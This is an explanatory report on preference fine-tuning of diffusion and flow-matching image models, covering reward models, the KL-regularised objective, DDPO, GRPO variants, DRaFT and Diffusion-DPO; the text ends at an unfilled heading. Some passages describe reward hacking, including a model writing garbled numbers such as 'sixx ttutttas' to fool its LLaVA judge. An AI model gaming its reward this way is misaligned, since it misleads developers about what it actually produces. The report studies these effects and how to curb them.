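# Fine-tuning diffusion models on preference objectives: what it costs, what carries over, and when retraining is needed

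## What a diffusion model is and what preference fine-tuning asks of it

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion and Imagen are well-known examples, and the same technique also produces video, audio and designs for molecules. Developers first train a base model on a very large collection of captioned images. The base model learns to imitate the whole collection, including images of kinds that users wouldn't want, so developers often add preference fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that pushes the outputs towards what people say they like.

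Preference fine-tuning runs into trouble when people's preferences change. Suppose a team has fine-tuned an image model to score well on the LAION aesthetic predictor, a free network that gives pictures a numerical score for attractiveness, and a client then asks for posters in the style of pop art. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Paintings by Edouard Cortès, who specialised in Paris street scenes, got a median score of 7.09, while Andy Warhol's work got 5.22. Further training on the old score would probably take the model further from what the client wants, so the team has to work out how much of its earlier fine-tuning it can keep.

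### How the model makes an image

Training begins by destroying images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a clean image x₀ and corrupt it in T small steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning an independent bell-curve error on every number that makes up the image:

x_t = √(1 − v_t) · x_{t−1} + √v_t · ε

Here ε is fresh noise and v_t sets how much of it step t adds. Ho and colleagues write β_t for this quantity, but β has a different meaning below. They used 1,000 steps, with v_t rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. This forward process involves no learning, and by the last step almost nothing of the image remains.

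Adding Gaussian noise in many small steps is equivalent to adding a larger amount once, so the training program can jump straight to any step. It picks an image, a step number and some noise, then mixes the noise into the image in the amount set by the step number. The network takes the noisy image and predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual noise. Text-to-image models also give the network the prompt, written c. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which saves a good deal of computation.

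Generation runs the other way. The program draws pure noise x_T, and at each step it uses the network's guess to compute a mean μ_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights. It then draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian around that mean:

p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = N( μ_θ(x_t, t, c), σ_t² I )

A Gaussian is a reasonable model of each denoising step only because the steps are small. When a step removes very little noise, there is little uncertainty about which slightly cleaner image the noisy one came from, and a Gaussian approximates that uncertainty well enough.

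Many newer systems, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, use a close relative of diffusion called flow matching. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) describes the method. Training mixes an image z₀ with noise ε along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε, and the network learns to predict the velocity ε − z₀. Following that velocity backwards turns noise into an image without adding fresh randomness along the way. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) notes that a flow model has a matching noisy process with the same distribution of images at every noise level. In this report, "diffusion model" therefore covers both unless the difference matters.

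Neither recipe gives a convenient way to ask how probable a finished image was. A language model can answer the equivalent question about a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words. In a diffusion model, endlessly many sequences of noisy intermediate images could have ended in the same x₀, and the probability of x₀ is the total over all of them:

p_θ(x₀ | c) = ∫ p_θ(x₀, x₁, …, x_T | c) dx₁ … dx_T

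Even for the 32-by-32-pixel images in one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, this integral runs over about three million variables. Nobody can compute it, so Ho and colleagues train on a bound instead. Each single step, however, is a Gaussian whose density is easy to write down. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difficulty of preference fine-tuning to this gap, because the standard methods need the probability of an image and have to use the probabilities of steps instead.

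### From choices to scores

Choosing between two pictures is easier than writing a formula for a good one, so the basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two images for the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected its pairs through a web application. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The version of the dataset used in the paper's experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users.

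For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors and gathered 798,090 choices between images, which included real photographs and the output of nine generators. For the training data, a contractor ranked four images at a time, which yields six pairs per ranking. For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the set, producing 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

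The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every image x has a hidden score r(x, c) for a given prompt, and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one image to the other:

P(x_w preferred to x_l | c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)]))

When two images have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either one. With a lead of one point, people choose the higher-scoring image about 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points, about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of zero has no special meaning. A reward model is a network trained to output r so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

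Four reward models come up often. Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, on Pick-a-Pic. HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP, trained on choices made by Wu and colleagues' contractors. ImageReward was trained on its own annotators' rankings. According to *AesRM* (2026), the LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's summary of an image and predicts the average rating people would give the image, and it was trained on AVA, a photography dataset. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so a beautiful image scores well even when it shows the wrong thing.

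Liu and colleagues compiled how often each model agrees with human choices, on its own data and on other people's:

| Reward model | ImageReward data (%) | HPSv2 data (%) | Pick-a-Pic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 72.6 | 56.8 |

PickScore and HPSv2 each do best on data from the same source as their training data. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, but it still beats ImageReward on the HPSv2 data, presumably because those pairs often compare an image from a strong generator with one from a weak generator, and appearance alone is enough to predict the preference. On Pick-a-Pic it scores 56.8%, the same as Kirstain and colleagues' random baseline, which is above 50% because their scoring gives half a point when either the prediction or the label is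 a tie, but not both.

Low accuracy is partly due to the models and partly due to disagreement between people. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its successor 2.0, but 93.1% of the time when comparing 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE. Kirstain and colleagues asked human "experts", who were their friends and colleagues, to predict users' choices. Their accuracy was 68.0%, slightly below PickScore's.

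A single score also has to represent everyone's preferences. Taylor and colleagues found that most of the aesthetic predictor's training ratings came from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. In their audit of the Metropolitan Museum's collection, 35 of 2,289 European paintings and none of the 13,054 works of Islamic art reached 6.5, a common cut-off for "high quality". *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits a separate reward to each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices. Most projects are closer to using one score for everyone, and their datasets, as Liu and colleagues note, record preferences at one point in time even though preferences keep changing.

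### The objective and its exact solution

With a reward in hand, the obvious plan is to make the model produce images that score as high as possible. That plan goes wrong, because the reward is only an imitation of human judgement and a model under enough pressure will find images that score well and look bad. This is reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The standard objective therefore adds a leash:

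maximise over p:  E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The distribution p is what the fine-tuned model produces, and E[r(x, c)] is its average reward over prompts and images. The reference p_ref is a frozen copy of the base model, which preserves what it learned in pretraining about how images look and how varied they can be. KL(p ‖ p_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from the reference. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as p favours images the base model would rarely produce. The regularisation strength β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025), which uses α for β, reports that too little regularisation can lead to reward hacking, while too much stops the model from improving.

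This problem has an exact answer, and the proof takes two lines. Define a new distribution by reweighting the base model:

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting p_ref back into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into

β · log Z(c) − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best possible model for that reward at that strength.

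Small changes in β can produce very different models. Suppose one image scores one point higher than another and the base model produces both equally often. At β = 10, the optimal model produces the higher-scoring image about 1.1 times as often as the other, and at β = 1, about 2.7 times as often. At β = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used in their main experiments, the ratio is about 22,000. The formula also multiplies by p_ref, so preference fine-tuning redistributes probability among images the base model can already produce, and an image it could never produce stays impossible at any β.

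Cheng and colleagues give two reasons why knowing the formula for p* isn't enough to sample images from it. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible image, and even with Z, p_ref(x) can't be computed for a given image because it involves an intractable integral. The remaining option is to train a network whose denoising steps produce images from a distribution close to p*. The KL term also needs a substitute during training, usually the sum of the divergences of the individual steps, which is an upper bound on the true value.

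### Rollouts and LoRA

Many training methods learn from rollouts, which are complete generations, from noise to image, made during training only so that a reward model can score them. Each rollout requires running the network once per denoising step, and some methods must also store the intermediate images. Other methods learn from stored preference pairs, so they don't need rollouts.

Developers rarely have to update the whole network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a small correction B·A, so that the layer uses W + B·A. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update would train 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-128 correction trains about one million. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion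 3, describes training rank-128 corrections on all linear layers with preference data, for 4,000 iterations on a model with two billion parameters and 2,000 on one with eight billion.

The LoRA correction is separate from the base model, so a developer can store it, remove it or turn it down. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports that scaling the LoRA weights moves a model smoothly between its base and fine-tuned states. LoRA reduces the number of weights that are trained, but every rollout still has to pass through the full network.

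### Three claims about retraining

Papers on this subject commonly say that preference fine-tuning is expensive, that its result transfers poorly, and that a new objective means training again.

Liu and colleagues rate the compute needed for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on rollouts, as high, and the compute needed for learning directly from pairs as moderate. Cheng and colleagues add that developers usually find a good reward mix and β by grid search, which multiplies the compute for one run by the number of settings they try. Neither group gives a figure in GPU-hours for this compute.

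"Transfers poorly" can refer to several problems, and a model could easily have one without another. Xie and colleagues write that once a developer updates the base model, "the alignment does not carry over and must be redone". Liu and colleagues are concerned that most public preference sets consist of Stable Diffusion images, which may misdirect a different model such as Midjourney. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes a generalisation problem in Diffusion-DPO, the best-known method that trains directly on preference pairs.

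The pop-art client raises the claim about new objectives. Oh and colleagues say that fine-tuning methods "require costly retraining whenever the reward objective changes". *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) notes that most reinforcement-learning methods optimise a single reward, although people have multiple preferences. Cheng and colleagues make the broadest claim, that developers must train a separate model for each configuration, which includes β as well as the reward. Unlike Liu and colleagues' survey, all of these papers propose a way to avoid retraining. This gives the researchers a reason to make retraining sound unavoidable for everyone else, but each proposed method is also evidence against the broadest version of its paper's own claim.

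## Training against a reward score

The simplest way to train towards the ideal model p* is to put its reweighting factor, exp(r/β), into the training loss.

### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression, or RWR, needs almost no new code. The program generates images, scores each one, and then runs the ordinary denoising training on them, with each image's loss multiplied by

w(x₀, c) = exp(r(x₀, c)/β) / Z

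If the images came from the base model and training maximised their weighted log-probability exactly, a flexible enough network would learn the distribution p*. But the denoising loss is derived only from a bound on that log-probability. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that reward-weighted regression (RWR) has no proper theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimises the reward only very approximately.

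The weights also become so uneven at small β that training on a batch can amount to training on its single best image. A larger β spreads the weight more evenly but pushes the model less strongly toward high-reward images. Black and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that keeps only the best tenth of the images, and it did about as well as the exponential weights.

RWR can run once, on a fixed set of images from the base model, or in rounds, with new images from the updated model each time. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) compared the one-round version with online training, which keeps generating new images as the model changes. Both methods fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward scores, one prompt at a time (such as "A green colored rabbit"), using 20,000 images each. The online models scored higher on all four prompts, and eight raters preferred their images for both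 quality and fit to the prompt. The one-round models often produced over-saturated colours. With fixed data, a model can only imitate the best images that the base model already made, while online training keeps scoring images from the improved model. However, the online method also used a different loss from RWR, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh images.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

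Policy-gradient methods don't need the probability of a finished image. They treat denoising as a series of decisions, in the terms that reinforcement learning uses for a robot or a game player:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, (c, t, x_t).
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, x_{t−1}.
- The policy, meaning the rule for choosing an action, is the Gaussian p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c).
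- The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is r(x₀, c).

Black and colleagues call their version denoising diffusion policy optimisation, or DDPO. The probability of a whole path from noise to image is the product of its step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient of the average reward is

∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

Every term in the sum is computable. For a Gaussian step, log p_θ is −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖²/(2σ_t²) plus a constant, so a positive reward moves the predicted mean towards the sampled noisy image, and a negative reward moves it away. DDPO subtracts each prompt's running average from the reward and divides by the running standard deviation, so a positive value means the image scored better than usual for its prompt. The formula doesn't use the derivative of r, so the reward can be any program that returns a number. Black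 and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file as one reward. For another, they had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describe each image, and then measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

In this basic form, the program must throw its images away after a single update, because the formula assumes that they came from the current weights. Importance sampling lets it reuse them. Each step's term gets multiplied by the ratio

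ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where p_old is the model that generated the images. The correction becomes unreliable when the two models drift apart, so DDPO uses clipping, a device from the language-model and robotics algorithm PPO. With A for the normalised reward, the objective for each step is

min( ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Once the ratio passes the limit in the direction set by the sign of A, the step contributes no further gradient. Black and colleagues had to set ε to 0.0001, which is very small for reinforcement learning. They used 256 images and made four updates in each round.

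Text-to-image models usually rely on classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction made with the prompt, performance deteriorated quickly after the first round, probably because the guidance setting no longer suited the changed network. They fixed this by using the guided prediction during training too.

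Black and colleagues compared DDPO with RWR in 2023 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used three rewards, for small files, large files and high LAION aesthetic scores, with animal names as prompts. For the same number of reward queries, DDPO reached higher rewards than both forms of RWR on all three tasks, and DDPO with importance sampling did slightly better than DDPO without it. RWR collected 10,000 images per round against DDPO's 256, so part of the gap could have come from stale data. Rerunning RWR with more frequent rounds improved its results up to a point, but they remained below DDPO's.

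*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports that the original aesthetic results in that comparison came from a buggy implementation of the reward. When Black reran the experiment, DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries.

### The per-step KL penalty

DDPO has no KL term, so only the length of the training run limits how far the model drifts from the base model. When Black and colleagues rewarded the model for drawing the right number of animals, it learned to write garbled numbers in the image instead, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA scored them as correct. They handled drift in general by inspecting the images and choosing the last checkpoint before quality deteriorated.

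DPOK, which Fan and colleagues developed at the same time, uses nearly the same policy gradient and adds a penalty at each step:

β · Σ_t E[ KL( p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ) ]

Both distributions are Gaussians with the same variance, so each KL term is ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖²/(2σ_t²), the scaled squared distance between the two models' predictions. The sum of these terms equals the divergence between whole denoising paths. Ignoring the intermediate images can't increase the divergence, so the sum is an upper bound on the divergence between finished images. The penalty would still be positive for two models that produced identical images through different denoising paths. To save computation, DPOK also drops one term from the exact gradient.

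On the rabbit prompt, training without the penalty could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it gave high ImageReward and aesthetic scores. DPOK also worked on larger prompt sets. With 183 prompts from the DrawBench collection, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the average aesthetic score stayed about the same (5.31 before, 5.35 after).

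Black and colleagues ran DDPO on DPOK's four prompts without a KL penalty and got higher scores than DPOK throughout. This is weak evidence against the penalty, because they took DPOK's numbers from its paper, used different training settings, and trained one model on all four prompts, whereas DPOK trained a separate model for each. On the prompt "four wolves in the park", the model's aesthetic score also began to fall within 25,000 reward queries, a kind of decline the penalty is meant to prevent.

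### Group-relative methods for flow matching

Policy gradients were slow to spread to larger models. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states that DDPO and DPOK become unstable beyond about 100 prompts, although Black and colleagues trained on 398. It also states that production systems mostly relied on ReFL and direct preference methods instead. Flow matching added another obstacle because its steps are normally deterministic. The only randomness comes from the starting noise, so there is no step probability to raise or lower.

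Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by generating the training images with the flow model's noisy counterpart. With t running from 1 (noise) down to 0 (image), that process is

dx = [ v + (σ_t²/2t) · (x + (1 − t)·v) ] dt + σ_t dw

Here v is the network's velocity and σ_t dw is fresh noise. The expression x + (1 − t)·v is the network's estimate of the noise already in the image, which follows from substituting v = ε − x₀. Because t runs downwards, the correction removes just enough of that noise to balance what σ_t dw adds. The distribution of images at every noise level therefore stays the same, but each step is now a Gaussian, so DDPO's formulas apply. The amount of added noise needs tuning. Liu and colleagues found that learning was slow with little added noise, and that with far too much, every image earned a reward of zero and training failed.

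The other ingredient is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which came from language models. The program generates G images for the same prompt and computes an advantage for each:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Four images with scores of 20, 21, 22 and 23 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The group's mean is the baseline, so training needs neither a second network to predict rewards nor a running average. But dividing by the standard deviation means that scores of 21.0, 21.1, 21.2 and 21.3 would get the same advantages, even though the differences might be noise in the reward model.

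Flow-GRPO also saves time by training on rough images made with fewer denoising steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally uses 40 steps, but Liu and colleagues used 10 during training and went back to 40 afterwards. Training ran more than four times faster and reached the same reward. Ten-step images look worse, but each image's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with those of the others in its group. Cutting to five steps brought no consistent further gain.

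The largest improvements came on tasks that a program can check. Flow-GRPO raised the model's score on GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95. GenEval uses an object detector to test whether an image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Accuracy at writing requested text in the image rose from 59% to 92%. With PickScore as the reward, the average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

Xue and colleagues published DanceGRPO in the same month, May 2025. It combines the same two ideas and applies them to older diffusion models, flow-matching models and video. They made several different choices:

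- All outputs for a prompt start from the same noise. In video generation, different starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking.
- Each update uses a random 60% of the denoising steps.
- With several reward models, the program normalises each reward within the group and then adds the advantages, because raw scores have different scales.
- There is no KL penalty by default.

The two papers disagree about the KL penalty. Xue and colleagues saw minimal differences in performance without it. Liu and colleagues found that the GenEval score reached 0.95 either way, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. They also report that the penalty makes training longer, and that stopping early doesn't have the same effect. The results are compatible if "performance" means the reward being trained. DanceGRPO's own tests on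 FLUX.1 also show that the trained reward can rise while another measure falls. Training on HPS-v2.1, a version of the human preference score, raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP's measure of fit to the prompt as a second reward raised GenEval to 0.687. A developer who drops the KL penalty probably needs a second reward like this to protect qualities that the first doesn't measure.

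### Making the rollouts cheaper

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that more than 200 papers had built on Flow-GRPO by early 2026. Many of them try to fix the same two weaknesses. Flow-GRPO generates many complete images for every update, and it gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, even though early steps determine the layout and late steps determine the detail.

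MixGRPO adds randomness only within a short window of denoising steps, trains on those steps, and moves the window during training. The other steps are deterministic, so a faster solver can handle them. TreeGRPO lets several images share their early steps and then branch. If two branches from the same noisy image earn different rewards, the difference must come from the steps after the split. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses rollouts from earlier versions of the model and uses importance sampling to correct for the difference between those versions and the current one.

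Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, combine branching with a new advantage. In ordinary GRPO, the advantage depends on an image's reward and not on how often the model already produces such images, so a model can keep reinforcing one successful style. TMPO uses

A_i = log q_i − log p_i

where p_i is the share of the group's probability that the current model gives to rollout i, and q_i is the share it would have if probability were proportional to the exponential of a scaled reward. A good image that the model rarely makes gets a large positive advantage. Unlike p*, this target contains no base-model term, so it favours variety without holding the model close to its pretraining.

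Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with each method, using PickScore as the reward:

| Method | Seconds per iteration | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 22.60 |
| Flow-GRPO | 108.9 | 24.21 |
| MixGRPO | 103.5 | 23.93 |
| TreeGRPO | 79.1 | 23.66 |
| TMPO | 68.3 | 24.28 |

TMPO scores only slightly higher than Flow-GRPO, but it is faster and produces more varied images. MixGRPO saved only about 5% of the time in this test because the rollouts had just six steps, which left little time to save. Liu, He and Li report a 71% reduction for its accelerated variant, MixGRPO-Flash.

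DiffusionNFT makes a bigger change by not using step probabilities at all. As Liu, He and Li describe it, the program generates finished images with any sampler, divides them into high-reward and low-reward groups, and adds noise to them as in pretraining. It then trains the network to fit the high-reward images better and the low-reward images worse. They report that this is 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and raises the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. The same base model scored 0.63 in the Flow-GRPO paper, and the 0.24 is probably its score without classifier-free guidance.

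Advantage weighted matching, or AWM, is simpler still. It multiplies the ordinary flow-matching loss by the advantage:

A_i · ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (ε − x₀)‖²

This is very close to reward-weighted regression. The main differences are that the weight comes from a comparison within a group and can be negative, which pushes the network away from bad images. Liu, He and Li report a 24-fold speed-up over Flow-GRPO. They also describe an ablation study that separately varied the training objective, the probability estimate and the sampler. The probability estimate mattered most, and the bound on a finished image's log-probability worked better than exact step probabilities in nearly every combination.

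That finding weakens the 2023 explanation of why RWR lost to DDPO. Black and colleagues objected that RWR relies on a bound, but methods that rely on the same kind of bound now outperform those that avoid it. RWR more likely lost because it lacked negative examples and its weights let a few images dominate. The size of the speed-up is less certain. The ablation study's best combination was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, whereas the individual methods' papers report 20 to 25 times, so the multiples seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

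### Backpropagating through the reward

All of these methods learn from one score per image. But the four common reward models are neural networks, so we can also calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the score. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training, can carry this information back through the denoising steps to the diffusion model's weights. The update then uses information about how to improve the image as well as its score.

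Memory is the obstacle, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every calculation it passes through, and a 50-step generation runs the network 50 times. ReFL, which the *ImageReward* paper introduced, avoids most of this memory use. It denoises without storing intermediate results until it reaches a randomly chosen late step, where it predicts the finished image in one jump and scores the prediction. The gradient passes through only the network run that made the prediction.

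*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* starts with the full version of its method, DRaFT, which backpropagates through all 50 sampling steps. DRaFT trains only LoRA weights and uses gradient checkpointing, which stores the noisy image at each step and recalculates everything else when needed. Prabhudesai and colleagues proposed a very similar method, AlignProp, within days of DRaFT in 2023. AlignProp randomly chooses how many steps to backpropagate through in each update.

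Backpropagating through fewer steps turned out to work better as well as saving computation. DRaFT-K generates the whole image but sends the gradient back only through the last K steps. The table shows HPSv2 scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after 10,000 updates:

| Method | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.350 |
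| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

Backpropagating through many sampling steps works poorly because the gradient explodes. To find how an early step affects the final image, backpropagation multiplies the sensitivities of all the steps that follow. If each step magnified a small change by 10%, 50 steps would magnify it about 117 times, and the earliest steps would dominate the gradient. In the DRaFT experiments, gradients grew as K increased, and for K above 30 the gradient pointed in a direction almost unrelated to that of DRaFT-1. Capping the size of the gradient helped the 50-step version, but it still did worse than shorter chains.

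Training on the last step alone can change more than fine details because the same LoRA weights act at every step. When the researchers switched the trained weights on for only the last few steps of generation, the images barely changed. The weights had to be on for at least 10 to 20 steps to have a substantial effect. The truncated gradient still doesn't account for how the layout set in early steps affects the score, so it is probably better suited to style than to getting the number or placement of objects right.

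DRaFT-LV (low variance) improves on DRaFT-1 by reusing each generated image. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, reruns the last step, and sums the reward gradients over several such repeats. With two repeats, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more computation. The increase is small because generating the original image takes most of the computation.

According to the same paper, its methods maximise the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. If DDPO needs 50,000 reward queries to reach 7.4, a method 200 times as fast would need about 250. The speedup measures how quickly the score rises on 45 animal prompts, and the models eventually produced nearly identical images. The two methods also used different learning rates, and DRaFT trained LoRA weights while DDPO updated the whole denoising network. A large advantage is still to be expected,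 because a gradient carries much more information than a score.

Faster early progress in training doesn't guarantee a higher final score. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS-v2.1 with several methods. The base model scored 0.239, and ReFL raised that to 0.357. Of the policy gradient methods, the older DDPO reached 0.297 and the newer DanceGRPO reached 0.365.

### Choosing a method

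If the reward is differentiable, as all four of the common preference scores are, DRaFT-LV or ReFL is the natural first choice. Developers can sometimes make a reward differentiable. Standard JPEG software has no usable gradient, so the DRaFT researchers rewrote the compression algorithm in a differentiable form. They also used an object detector's confidence scores to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market. Other rewards can't be made differentiable this way, including the number of spelling mistakes in a sign or the verdict of a commercial model that returns only text. These need a policy gradient or a newer method such as DiffusionNFT or AWM.

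The compute needed for each reward query matters most when the reward isn't differentiable, because learning from scores alone takes many more queries. The aesthetic predictor needs almost no compute, whereas Black and colleagues ran LLaVA on a separate machine with eight A100 GPUs. When the reward takes a lot of compute, it makes sense to get several updates out of each image, through importance sampling or the reuse of old rollouts. When generation takes most of the compute, shorter rollouts and shared early steps save more. RWR is still an option for someone who already has a large set of scored images and can't easily collect more, since it tolerates old data better than a policy gradient does.

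Backpropagating through a differentiable reward can take more memory than is available. Even DRaFT-1 must backpropagate through the reward model and the decoder that turns the compressed image into pixels. With video, both have to process many frames, and Xue and colleagues cite ReFL's memory use as a reason to prefer DanceGRPO for video. A policy gradient method only runs the reward model forwards, and it can process the denoising steps one at a time.

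The team with the pop-art client could score each poster by how closely CLIP rates it as matching the words "pop art". CLIP is differentiable and small, so DRaFT-LV would be a sensible start, though the team would need to watch closely for posters that all look the same. If the client also wants the brand name spelled correctly, the team could use a text-recognition program to count the wrong letters. That count has no gradient, so training on spelling would need a method like Flow-GRPO.

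## Training directly on preference pairs

A developer who has a record of people's choices can train on them directly, without building a reward model to summarise them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this for language models, and Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO, which also needs no rollouts. Training adds noise to stored pairs of images and compares how well two copies of the network predict that noise. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, Stable Diffusion 3's preference training used this method.

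### From the ideal model to a loss on pairs

The formula for the ideal model, p* = p_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, gives the best model for a known reward. Rearranging it gives the reward for which a known model would be the best:

r(x, c) = β · log[ p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ] + β · log Z(c)

DPO replaces p* with the model being trained, p_θ. An image then has a high reward if p_θ produces it more often than the base model does. This is called the implicit reward because no separate network computes it.

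Nobody can compute Z(c), but it drops out. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and both scores contain the same β · log Z(c). With S(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), the loss for a preferred image x_w and a rejected image x_l is

L = −log S( β · log[ p_θ(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c) ] − β · log[ p_θ(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c) ] )

This is the loss developers use to fit a reward model to people's choices, except that the scores come from the diffusion model's own probabilities.

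DPO also inherits a limitation of Bradley–Terry, which assumes that preferences come from a score for each image. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits their choices. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) avoids this assumption by training each version of the model to produce images that people would prefer to the previous version's. This requires a judge for new images throughout training, so it gives up much of DPO's convenience.

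### Making the loss computable

A language model can use this loss as it stands. For a diffusion model, p_θ(x | c) is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO works with whole denoising paths, as DDPO does. The loss averages over the paths that could have ended in each stored image:

L = −log S( β · E[ log( p_θ(path_w) / p_ref(path_w) ) − log( p_θ(path_l) / p_ref(path_l) ) ] )

Liu and colleagues set out the two approximations that make this usable.

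The logarithm for a path is a sum over all T steps, and T is usually 1,000. A sum of T terms equals T times their average, so it would be convenient to pick one random step and multiply its term by T. The obstacle is that the average sits inside the curved function −log S. Jensen's inequality gets round this: for a convex function, which −log S is, the function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Therefore

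−log S( E[u_t] ) ≤ E[ −log S(u_t) ]

where u_t is βT times the difference between the two images' log-ratios at step t. If u_t were 0 at one step and 2 at another, the left side would be 0.31 and the right side 0.41. Training minimises the right side, which is an upper bound on the intended loss, and each update can use a single random timestep.

The program still needs the noisy images that the model would have passed through on its way to the stored image. It can't sample them by running the model, because denoising starts from noise and may end at a different image. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the forward process, which adds the right amount of noise to the stored image. This would be exact if the model's denoising perfectly reversed the noising, which is what pretraining aims for. Unlike Jensen's inequality, this substitution doesn't guarantee a bound, and it may become less accurate as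 fine-tuning changes the model.

The Gaussian formulas then reduce everything to denoising errors. Writing e for the squared distance between the true noise and a network's prediction of it, the final loss is

L = −log S( −β̄ · [ (e_θ − e_ref for the preferred image) − (e_θ − e_ref for the rejected image) ] )

The effective strength β̄ combines β, T and a weight for each timestep, which most papers treat as constant. This combination explains why papers on pair training report β values in the thousands. Each pair takes four network runs, two with the trained model and two with the frozen reference. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss for flow matching, with errors in the predicted velocity instead of the noise.

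### One update in numbers

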